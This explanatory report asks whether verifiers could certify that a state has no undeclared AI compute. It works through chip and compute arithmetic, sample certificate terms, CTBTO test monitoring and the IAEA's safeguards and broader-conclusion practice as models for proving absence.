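# Can verifiers certify that a state has no undeclared AI compute?

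## What would it mean to certify that a state has no undeclared AI compute?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap how much compute anyone may use to train a new model, or require safety tests before development continues. Any such agreement would need verification, a way for the parties to detect violations. Inspectors can visit the data centers that a state has reported. It is harder to show that the state has no others, and no stock of AI chips, at home or perhaps abroad, that it should have reported but did not. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes a comparable finding for nuclear material each year, called the "broader conclusion", but nobody makes one for AI.

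No agreement in force in December 2026 requires anyone to certify that a state has no undeclared AI compute. The United States and China, the two states that matter most to the question, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in September 2026, along with a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House and the Chinese State Council published near-identical texts (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump argued against regulating AI because rules might slow innovation, while Xi wanted humans to keep control of it (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne,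 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these announcements commits either country to report chips or open data centers to inspectors. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, but its 40 experts assess evidence and set no rules (The Next Web, 2026). The certificate is hypothetical for now, and ideas about how to verify it come mostly from research papers.

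### Chips, operations and data centers

In a training run, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model does well on its training data. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, produced Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models have probably taken more, since training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

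A single chip is far too slow for a training run of that size. The Nvidia H100, a processor built for AI, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 8-bit precision common in frontier training. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to repeat the Grok 4 run. No real run keeps its chips at peak speed. If they averaged a third of it, the run would take 24,000 chip-years, or about three months on 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes the growth of training runs to more chips in parallel, longer runs and better chips. Developers can to some extent substitute one of these for another. Epoch AI suggests, for example, that they could add chips if runs stop getting longer.

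Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates this figure by adding up the peak operations per second of all the chips at 8-bit precision and dividing the total by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100e. The unit measures arithmetic speed but not memory or the links between chips, so two stocks with the same H100e figure may not be equally good for training.

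Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other, usually within 10 km, that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. A cluster is the computing equipment inside. Counted this way, the largest data center in early December 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It holds an estimated 1,475,000 H100e, and its computing equipment alone can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50%, so the whole site would draw roughly 1,500 to 1,900 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. At Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, a second Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion.

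All of those chips together, again at a third of peak speed, could repeat the Grok 4 run in about six days. That is the fastest case, because a data center may split its chips among several jobs. Developers have also networked several campuses into a single cluster, though Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and so far demonstrated only below frontier scale. A hidden cluster could therefore be spread across several sites, which makes verification harder.

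Proposals for verification start from compute because of sizes like these. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), gave five arguments for this approach: frontier AI needs compute, large amounts of it are detectable, governments can restrict access to it, anyone can measure it, and few companies have it or make it. (One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.) Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare compute with other things a verifier might try to account for. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space. But the Board's argument about detectability is only that chips in bulk are easier to monitor than code. The value of a certificate depends on whether they are so easy to find that an unsuccessful search is strong evidence that a state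 has no undeclared chips.

### What a verifier might claim

Most of the proposals begin with declarations. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, organizations that own or use large amounts of AI compute would confidentially report what they have and how they use it, and a verifier would check that the declarations are correct and complete. Suppose a state declares twenty data centers. Its declaration is correct if all twenty exist, hold the chips the state listed and do the work it described. The declaration is complete if the state has no other data centers and left nothing out about those twenty.

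"Undeclared" is therefore narrower than "secret" or "illegal". A site unknown to the public still counts as declared if the state reported it to the verifier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses "unauthorized" data centers, such as ones that exceed an agreed size limit. A state could build one of these and report it in full, and it would then be declared. A university's rack of fifty chips is also not undeclared if the agreement never required anyone to report that few chips.

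A verifier might want to certify that the state uses its declared sites as stated. For this, according to Baker and colleagues, the verifier must check that the declared work took place as described (their subgoal 1.A), that it complied with the rules (1.B), and that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work (2.A). A second, separate claim is that the known sites contain no hidden chips, for instance in a locked hall left off the inspectors' tour (2.B.1). A third is that the state has no undeclared sites, and no large stock of chips spread over many small ones (2.B.2).

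Verifiers do not know where to look for undeclared sites and dispersed stocks. At a declared site, by contrast, inspectors can count racks, meter the power supply and question the staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside the employees of labs and data centers, and compares an unapproved training run there to a plane trying to leave a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison seems plausible for sites where inspectors are present, but the proposal does not help with sites that nobody has reported.

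Outsiders do not have a full list of AI data centers, even where owners make little effort to hide them. Epoch AI looks for data centers in satellite images, building permits, company statements and news reports, and it estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent facilities, most of them American, and has never tried to list everything, so this figure is not the chance of finding a hidden site. An intelligence service would also have better sources, while a state with something to hide would publish no permits.

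Good monitoring at declared sites also makes undeclared sites matter more, because a state that intends to cheat will choose the route on which the verifier is least likely to catch it. Baker and colleagues therefore consider a whole verification system roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal. They also note that a state could hide some chips at declared sites and some elsewhere, each amount too small to count as a violation, and use the two together. To guard against this, they propose a margin, for example setting the threshold for each route at half the overall one.

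### A sample certificate

Taken literally, "no undeclared AI compute" is hopeless as a finding. One unreported chip in a drawer would make it false, and no search could exclude that. The phrase becomes testable only when somebody fixes a quantity, a period, a territory and a standard of confidence. A certificate that does so might read:

> The verifier judges it at least 90% probable that State A's undeclared AI chips outside its declared sites totaled less than 100,000 H100-equivalents throughout 2027. The total covers all such chips on State A's territory and any abroad that its government or companies own or rent, whether at one site or many, in use or in storage.

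Each of the numbers could be different. The 100,000 H100e is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives the same share for Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In September 2024 the largest AI data center in the world, Colossus 1, had that capacity. By the arithmetic above, a site of that capacity could repeat the Grok 4 run in three months. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, its computing equipment would draw about 85 MW, and Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW are harder to find. Older chips would need more power, which would make the site easier to find.

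Baker and colleagues set a much lower threshold of thousands of high-end chips working for several months, wherever the chips are, though they concede that hundreds of thousands might be more practical. A low threshold catches more, but it requires the verifier to inspect smaller computing facilities and eventually consumer hardware. A threshold of 100,000 H100e would let a state hide 99,000 and still be certified. How much hidden compute an agreement could tolerate depends on what the chips could do, and 100,000 is only a placeholder. Measurement error will also blur the threshold in practice. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for data centers other than the record holders to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth about 80% of the time, so a site that looks like 80,000 H100e from outside could easily have 120,000.

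The period matters because a smaller stock of compute can do the same work if it has longer. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100e would need about two years and five months to complete the Grok 4 training run. In an open race, that would be a poor investment, because if frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it would be more than forty times larger by the time the run finished. If an agreement froze the declared frontier, a slow hidden run would no longer fall behind in this way and might be well worth the wait. Improvements in training methods also make small hidden stocks more useful by reducing the hardware a run needs.

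"At no time" is a stronger claim than "not on December 31", which would be true even of a state that ran a hidden cluster in the spring and broke it up in the autumn. But it still covers only the past, and Wasil and colleagues want verification to give early warning, before the offending state has gained a meaningful advantage. A stock of 100,000 H100e that started training a model in January 2027 could finish in April. The verifier could not issue or refuse that year's certificate until January 2028, when the model would be nine months old.

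A certificate that covers only a state's territory can miss compute the state uses abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not settle who uses it, because many are available remotely through cloud services. For example, G42 owns the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, but OpenAI is the listed user. Epoch AI projected that the site would have 250,000 H100e by December 2026. A certificate limited to territory would include the site if it were issued for the Emirates, but not if it were issued for the United States. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting capacity in other jurisdictions as a way around verification that relies on the location of hardware or on tracing shipments. The sample certificate therefore counts chips abroad, which means the verifier depends on access to countries other than State A, some of which may not have signed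 any agreement. If the host state is a party and has declared the data center, the rented chips are declared and the remaining question is how they are used. If it is not a party, the chips may not have been declared at all, and the agreement has to settle whether the tenant must report them.

Baker and colleagues offer the 90% figure as an example of what a verifier might find sufficient. If ten states each received a certificate that only just met this standard, on average one of them would be hiding a stock above the limit. The figure is different from a 90% detection probability, which is the chance that a search would find a hidden stock if there were one. The certificate concerns the chance that no such stock exists, given everything the verifier knows, and that depends partly on how likely a hidden program seemed before the search. A verifier with strong prior reasons to suspect State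 A could carry out a search with a 90% detection probability, find nothing, and still be unable to certify the state.

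## Why is absence harder to establish than presence?

A single discovery can prove that a state has undeclared compute, but certifying that it has none requires grounds for a claim about every place where the compute could be. Suppose inspectors open a warehouse that State A never declared and find 100,000 H100-equivalents running inside. That would be proof, whatever they found elsewhere. If they find no chips, they have learned only that none were in that warehouse on that day. Before they could certify that State A has no undeclared compute, they would also need grounds for ruling out every other building, mine and tunnel in the country, and any data halls that State A rents abroad.

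The same asymmetry also helps the verifier, who needs to find a hidden program only once, while the state has to keep it hidden at every site for as long as it lasts. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues on this basis that several layers of detection can make cheating too risky to try. But a technical check can fail because of evasion, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Somebody therefore has to confirm that a hidden site exists before it can settle the question.

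### Trust, cost and evasion

A verifier that finds undeclared compute can show it to others by publishing photographs and serial numbers or taking diplomats to the site. If it finds nothing, it can only report that it looked, and readers must trust that the inspectors chose the right places, had working instruments and came under no pressure. Good instruments do not remove this problem. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) rated the United States' own systems for detecting nuclear tests above the international network, but warned that secrecy limits their use in diplomacy. A negative finding from secret methods is unlikely to persuade a rival, but describing the methods might show a cheater where the gaps are. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each additional measure of assurance about AI may also expose the inspected state's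 strategically valuable information.

Establishing absence also takes much more inspection. Imagine a country with 5,000 buildings that could house a forbidden cluster, and a team that can inspect ten a week. With a good tip, the team might find the cluster within a week. Without one, inspecting every building would take nearly ten years, and the owner could meanwhile move the chips into a building the team had already cleared. The number of candidate buildings also rises as the limit on cluster size falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and cites an estimate of roughly 500 data centers worldwide above 10 MW. At that power draw per chip, 10 MW would run about 7,700 H100s. Baker and colleagues suggest a limit of a few thousand chips, so a data center too small to be among those 500 could still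 hold a forbidden cluster. A cluster could also be hidden in a building that doesn't look like a data center.

Absence is also harder to establish because states can evade detection. Unlike an earthquake, a government with something to hide may well change its plans when seismologists build a new station. In a conventional underground nuclear test, the bomb sits in close contact with the rock, which carries much of the shock to distant sensors. A state can muffle the explosion by setting it off inside a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. Those searching for hidden tests adapt too. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced that it had detonated chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on September 30, 2026, to improve its ability to detect muffled tests.

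Evasion also makes a verifier's track record hard to assess. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest monitoring systems for nuclear treaties, including the one for test bans, but a violation that everybody missed would not appear in the record.

### When an empty search counts as evidence

People often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In 1895 the geologist Thomas Sheppard credited the remark to another geologist, Dugald Bell, during a dispute about whether an ice sheet had once covered part of England. Two years later, on a related question, Bell himself argued from missing evidence that the sea could not have submerged the land, because it would have left traces all over the country and there were hardly any.

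A search that finds nothing can be strong or weak evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained why in 2009 using the law of likelihood: an observation favors one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and favors it more strongly the greater the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose someone searches a small apartment for a dog and finds none. The search would almost certainly have found a dog if there were one, so the empty result is strong evidence that there isn't. A search for a contact lens on a thick carpet would probably fail whether or not the lens was there, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the lens is absent. It is still some evidence, because an empty result is slightly more probable when there is no lens. Strictly speaking, then, the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false. Sober's explanation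 is that the saying survives because it usually seems harmless to treat a small difference as no difference.

For State A, the verifier needs to estimate how likely this particular search was to find a stock of the stated size if it was hidden by people who expected a search. An estimate based on ordinary commercial data centers would be far too high. If nobody has looked very hard, the lack of reports of a secret data center in State A is only weak evidence that none exists. The verifier can use Bayes' rule to combine the search result with its earlier suspicions.

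### Three ways to establish a negative

The most obvious way to establish absence is to search everywhere. This works when the space is bounded, the searcher can see all of it, and nothing can move into a part already searched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses a case of this kind, in which the operator of an AI cluster tries to prove to a verifier that no undeclared workloads ran on it. This is technically difficult, but the verifier knows which cluster to examine.

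A second method is to control every route by which the thing could have arrived. A guard who has stood at the only door of a room since it was empty can say what is inside without going in. This works only if the room was empty at the start, there is no other door, and nobody slipped past the guard.

Absence can also be easier to establish when an activity sends out a signal that reaches the observer wherever it happens. In late August 1949, the Soviet Union carried out its first nuclear test. According to the National Academies, the United States had not suspected a test but detected it through routine air sampling over the Pacific. Nobody had to visit the Soviet Union or know where to look. If such a signal is reliable, failing to detect it is good evidence that the activity has not happened.

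### The nuclear-test monitoring network

The most developed example of inferring absence from a lack of signals comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, but its organization, the CTBTO, still runs the monitoring network. In February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified and operating (CTBTO, 2026).

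The complete network will have 321 stations, plus 16 laboratories. According to the National Research Council, 170 stations record seismic waves in the ground, 11 record sound in the oceans and 60 record very low-frequency sound in the air. The other 80 collect radioactive particles, and half of those also collect radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test for weeks. Seismic waves lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 km from their source, so stations outside a large country can monitor its interior.

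This design eases two of the practical difficulties. The cost does not grow with the number of places where a state could dig a tunnel, and the annual budget for the whole planet is about $130 million, according to a CTBTO (2026) factsheet. The results are also easier to trust, because every member state can obtain and analyze the data itself. After two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024, people on social media claimed that Iran had tested a bomb. The CTBTO's analysts found that the events were entirely consistent with earthquakes, and its head, Robert Floyd, recalled that countries "breathed a sigh of relief", Rudaw reported.

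However, a finding that no test occurred can be made confidently only for explosions above a certain size. In October 2025, the CTBTO (2025) stated that its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". By February 6, 2026, the CTBTO (2026) had narrowed this claim to explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd said in April that his organization is "way less confident" below that threshold.

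A threshold of this kind is probabilistic and varies by place. The National Research Council defined it as the size of event the network would detect with 90% probability at enough stations to locate the event. With the stations available in 2007, that meant between 220 and 560 tons worldwide, depending on how well the local rock carries seismic waves, and between 90 and 220 tons in Asia, Europe and North Africa. The single figure of 500 tonnes is therefore probably cautious for much of the Northern Hemisphere, at least for a test that nobody has tried to muffle.

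A recent dispute shows how hard it is to resolve an accusation when the signals fall below the threshold. On February 6, 2026, a US official accused China of conducting a secret, muffled nuclear test near its old test site at Lop Nur on June 22, 2020, and China denied it. The CTBTO said the same day that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time alleged. Eleven days later it added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but that they were far too weak for it to judge their cause with confidence. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reached no conclusive finding.

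Kitov (2026) writes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that if the organization reports no explosion, then either an explosion was too small for the network to detect, the data center missed it, or there was none. Kitov reprocessed three days of data from the region by comparing them with recordings of past events nearby. This more sensitive method found 30 events, while the official bulletin listed one. Their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry, though analysts would still need to review them. The National Research Council counts about 21 seismic events a day worldwide above magnitude 4.0, and ten times as many for each unit lower. That implies several hundred a day above 2.75, the magnitude that a US official gave for the alleged test.

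Muffling can make a larger test look like one of these smaller events. Liang notes that a chamber in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 1,000-ton explosion, twice the threshold, might then look like one of 25 to 50 tons. Kitov estimates that this would require a cavity about 20 meters in radius. But according to the National Research Council, a muffled explosion is more likely to leak radioactive gas, because it does not heat the surrounding rock as an unmuffled one does. Muffling would therefore increase the risk that air-sampling stations detect the test.

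### Which way is open for compute?

A verifier can try to search everything inside declared sites. A whole country is too large to search this way, so the verifier would first need evidence that narrows the area, as a seismic record does for a nuclear test. The test-ban treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometers, about one ten-thousandth of China. Inspectors looking for undeclared chips would seldom have evidence that narrows the search as much.

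AI training produces no signal that crosses continents. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but a verifier has to look in the right place to notice either. Uppsala University (2026) applies lessons from the test-ban system in proposing a "Global AI Monitoring Network", which would use power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from equipment. Anomalies could trigger inspections automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. The proposal may well be useful, but it is only partly comparable to seismic monitoring. Seismic waves cross a border without the government's cooperation, whereas grid data come from the state's own utilities and a cheating state will not volunteer reports. A hidden site might not even use the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some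 aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

Human sources are perhaps the closest thing to a signal that can come from anywhere. An engineer who leaks a document can expose a site that no satellite has photographed, and according to the same report, spies, whistleblowers and interviews should add confidence that no secret work is under way. But nobody can say how large a hidden project must be before a leak becomes 90% likely, so there is no equivalent of the 500-tonne threshold for human sources.

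Controlling the routes by which a state gets chips looks more promising, because a state cannot assemble a large cluster without chips and few companies can make them. Baker and colleagues add that data centers also need many other specialized components, so suppliers' records could help to reveal a hidden one. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But for undeclared chips, a good deal depends on whether the state began with no uncounted chips and whether verifiers can watch every route by which it gets more. Companies and governments bought large numbers of chips before any verifier began to count. Smugglers may get others past the verifiers, and a state with its own chip factories could make more itself.

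## How does the IAEA conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities?

The IAEA has the same two problems with uranium and plutonium that a verifier would have with AI chips. It has to learn what a state had when inspections began, and it has to notice anything the state later makes or imports without reporting it. The Agency, founded in 1957, is an autonomous organization within the United Nations system. According to *Treaty Verification* (2025), a tutorial from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Agency's main job in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is to make and carry out safeguards agreements. Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and other technical checks by which the Agency tries to establish that nobody is turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. Each year its staff report their conclusions about individual states to the 35-country Board of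 Governors.

### The state's accounts

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including any under its control abroad. As the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* explains, the state first lists its nuclear material in an initial report. Inspectors check this inventory and the later changes that the state reports. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has opened a container or moved fuel. During 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

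The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about states that don't have to report their initial inventory of nuclear material. Many states with little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the inspection rules. Under the original 1974 text, such a state did not have to submit this initial report, and the IAEA had no right to carry out verification there. For 2024, the IAEA drew no conclusion about the 15 states that still used this text, including Bhutan, Kiribati and Samoa. This was because it could not verify what they had, presumably not because anyone suspected a state like Kiribati of building a bomb.

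A comprehensive safeguards agreement gives the IAEA authority to check that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. But it gives inspectors few tools for checking completeness, because auditing a declared reactor's records reveals little about an undeclared plant. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret weapons program in Iraq, member states negotiated additional tools, which the IAEA Board approved in 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol.

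### Wider declarations and complementary access

A state with an Additional Protocol in force must tell the Agency about much more than its nuclear material. It describes every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel), even where the research uses no nuclear material. It lists the workshops that make centrifuge parts and certain other equipment, reports exports of such equipment, and outlines its nuclear plans for the next ten years. A hidden enrichment plant would need uranium, parts and specialists, and the more a state has declared about all three, the more chances the Agency has to find evidence that contradicts its declarations.

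Inspectors also gain a right of entry called complementary access. Under the model text, they normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. At nuclear sites and mines, they can enter just to check that nothing undeclared is there. At other declared locations, such as a centrifuge workshop, they can enter only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They can also ask to take environmental samples, meaning dust or other traces, at a place the state never declared. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at neighboring locations or by other means.

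None of this gives the Agency a right to search the country. Under the model text, the Agency must not verify the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors do not visit most of the territory, so the Agency has to rely on indirect evidence about it. Still, the IAEA treats the protocol as indispensable. In states that have only a comprehensive agreement, it looks for signs of undeclared activity but says it cannot give "credible assurance" that there is none. In 2023 there were 45 such states, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

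### The state evaluation

Evaluators check whether the state's declarations, inspectors' findings and information from elsewhere are all consistent. The outside information includes scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite images (more than 2,800 in 2025, according to Xinhua) and information from third parties, which can include other governments' intelligence.

According to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the agency can conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities only after it has evaluated everything it knows about the state's nuclear work, used complementary access where necessary, and addressed every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency. For example, suppose a state reports that it exported 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate in a year, but the buyer's customs records show only 150. The 50-tonne discrepancy might come from a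 clerical error or a shipment that arrived the following January, but the IAEA still has to ask about it.

The Agency also writes a plan for each state, called a state-level approach. Its analysts work out the technically plausible ways the state could obtain material for a weapon, a step called acquisition path analysis. They then choose inspections to cover those routes. A country with power reactors might divert spent fuel to a hidden plant that extracts plutonium. A country with only a uranium mine would have to build nearly everything else first, so inspectors would pay more attention to equipment imports and to what happens to the ore. By the end of 2023, the IAEA had such plans for 135 states with comprehensive agreements. Those states held 97% of the safeguarded material in all states with comprehensive agreements.

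### From "no indication" to "all nuclear material"

The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* sets out the standard wording for a state with both agreements in force. The Agency's staff must complete their evaluations and find no indication that anyone diverted declared material, no indication of undeclared production at declared locations, and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". They can then draw the broader conclusion, "on this basis", that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

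The Agency uses the words "on this basis" to move from findings about its evidence to a conclusion about the state. That inference is only as strong as the search behind it. The Agency does not publish a detection probability with its conclusion, or an estimate of how large a program it could have missed. Both would be hard to calculate, since much of the evidence consists of satellite pictures, trade records and officials' explanations.

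The IAEA can report "no indication" even when inspectors have noticed something odd. It requires only that it has found no indication "that, in its judgement, would give rise to a safeguards concern". Someone at the IAEA therefore has to decide whether the explanation for the 50 tonnes is good enough. Such judgements are unavoidable because any large nuclear industry will produce discrepancies, but they make the conclusion more an expert opinion than a measurement.

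Compared with the sample certificate for State A, the broader conclusion is precise about time and place, but it has no threshold or level of confidence. It covers one calendar year, and the one for the Netherlands applies only to the European part of the kingdom, because the Caribbean part has no Additional Protocol. People can easily take the conclusion for something firmer than it is. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, writes that it "confirms" the peaceful use of declared material, with no indication of anything undeclared, and calls it the highest level of assurance that the Agency provides. It is the highest level, but a state could receive it and still have a small laboratory that nobody found.

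For a state that does not qualify, the IAEA normally concludes only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", not that "all" nuclear material did. In 2023 it drew this narrower conclusion for Syria. In the same document, it repeated its view that a building destroyed there in 2007 was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The two findings are consistent because the conclusion covers only what Syria had declared.

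### How many states qualify

For 2025, the Agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The share of qualifying states has hardly changed since 2018.

| Year | States with both agreements | Broader conclusion | Evaluations ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 129 | 70 | 59 |
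| 2019 | 131 | 69 | 62 |
| 2022 | 134 | 74 | 60 |
| 2023 | 136 | 74 | 62 |
| 2024 | 137 | 75 | 61 |
| 2025 | 138 | 75 | 63 |

The 2024 row is one state short, evidently because it omits Kyrgyzstan, which had an Additional Protocol but still used the old text of the small quantities protocol.

"Ongoing" means that the IAEA has found no sign that the state diverted declared material but has not finished judging whether the state has anything undeclared. The list for 2023 included Iraq, Libya, Mexico, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which were probably not all waiting for the same reason. Some delays may be administrative. The IAEA complains that certain national authorities lack the legal powers, independence or technical ability to carry out their responsibilities, and that some states have no national accounting system at all.

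A state can wait more than a decade for its first conclusion. Japan, which has one of the world's largest civilian nuclear programs, received one for 2003, about four years after its Additional Protocol took effect. The United Arab Emirates waited about twelve years, until the conclusion for 2022, and Morocco, which has only a small research reactor, waited about thirteen, until 2024. The size of a program evidently does not alone determine how long the evaluation takes, and cooperation, staffing and the Agency's priorities may matter as much.

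States can also lose the conclusion. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* reported that the number of states with it fell from 70 to 69 that year because the Agency could not renew Libya's. The Agency moved Libya to the list of ongoing evaluations, where it still was in 2023. Libya probably also lost "integrated safeguards", a system available to states with the broader conclusion, under which the Agency inspects declared sites less intensively. The number of states under this system stayed at 67 in 2019 although one new state joined, so one must have left. In March 2023 the Agency told its members that ten drums of natural uranium concentrate it already knew about, containing about 2.5 tons in all, had gone missing from a Libyan site outside government control. This was not enough for a bomb, even with further processing. Most of it then turned up at the same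 site, according to Mining Weekly's *IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for*.

Ukraine had the broader conclusion for 2019 but later lost it. The European Union attributes the loss to conditions outside Ukraine's control, which keep inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. The EU adds that the Agency found no indications of a proliferation concern. An AI verifier that followed this practice would sometimes have to refuse a certificate to a state it believed was innocent.

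Inspectors can quickly lose track of even declared material, as happened in Iran. Military attacks hit several Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and a year later the Agency had still not returned to them. IAEA (2026) reported that the Agency had therefore lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium that it had counted before the attacks. Without access, seals or working cameras, it could no longer say where the uranium was.

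### The dispute over state-level judgments

Before the state-level approach, the Agency planned inspections largely by type of facility, so two reactors of the same design got much the same treatment in any country. This was even-handed, but it concentrated inspections where there were many declared facilities, and a hidden program could be elsewhere.

From about 2012, Russia and several other states objected to the alternative. They feared that officials would treat some governments more leniently than others, that intelligence supplied by a state's rivals would decide where inspectors went, and that the Agency was giving itself powers that no one had agreed to. The concern about intelligence had some basis, because a rival can forge a document or leave out the part that explains it, and the accused state may never see the evidence.

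The Agency replied with a report in 2013 and a longer supplementary document in 2014, which the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* still refers to. The Agency insisted that the approach created no new rights or obligations and that it would distinguish between states only on objective grounds, of which it listed six: the agreements in force and the conclusion already reached, the state's fuel cycle and technical abilities, the quality of its national accounting system, the measures the Agency can use there, the state's level of cooperation, and the Agency's past experience with it. According to the IAEA, the Board later noted that the staff intended to keep it informed of progress.

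Most of these grounds are fairly easy to check, such as whether a country has an enrichment plant. Cooperation is harder to judge, because a government that contests an inspection may be hiding something or may only be defending its legal rights. The list therefore limits the reasons officials may give but still leaves them discretion. The IAEA has kept trying to narrow that discretion. It reports that in 2023 it was still revising its methods to ensure "consistency and non-discrimination", and that its analysts used dedicated software to support the path analysis.

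The Agency kept using the approach despite the critics, and on balance it seems to have had the better argument. A finding about a whole state has to draw on evidence about that state, and the Agency would learn very little about undeclared reactors by inspecting every declared one in the same way. But the dispute would probably be worse over compute, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of using its intelligence to steer the inspectors.

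### Does compute have the same footholds?

Nuclear verification relies first on the fact that every nuclear weapon needs suitable uranium or plutonium, and the IAEA can define roughly how much is enough. Both materials have few uses outside the nuclear industry, so inspectors who find enriched uranium in an undeclared building have good reason to ask the state for an explanation. AI chips are a partial counterpart. Frontier training needs them in large numbers, and they are easier to count than the powders and liquids in a processing plant. But the number needed falls as training methods improve, whereas physics sets a much firmer minimum for the material in a bomb. Chips also have many ordinary uses, and an undeclared room full of them might belong to a bank, so inspectors could conclude little from finding one near the reporting threshold.

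The Agency also knows the steps by which a state can obtain weapons material. There are only a few routes through mining, enrichment, reactors and the extraction of plutonium, which makes acquisition path analysis possible. The routes to AI compute may be even easier to analyse, because so few companies can make the chips. But a state may already have completed the difficult steps. Once it has the chips, it needs only a building, power and cooling, which thousands of innocent projects also need. The opening inventory would therefore matter even more than it does for uranium. If a state withheld its inventory, an AI verifier would be in the same position as the IAEA is with Kiribati, but would have much more reason to worry.

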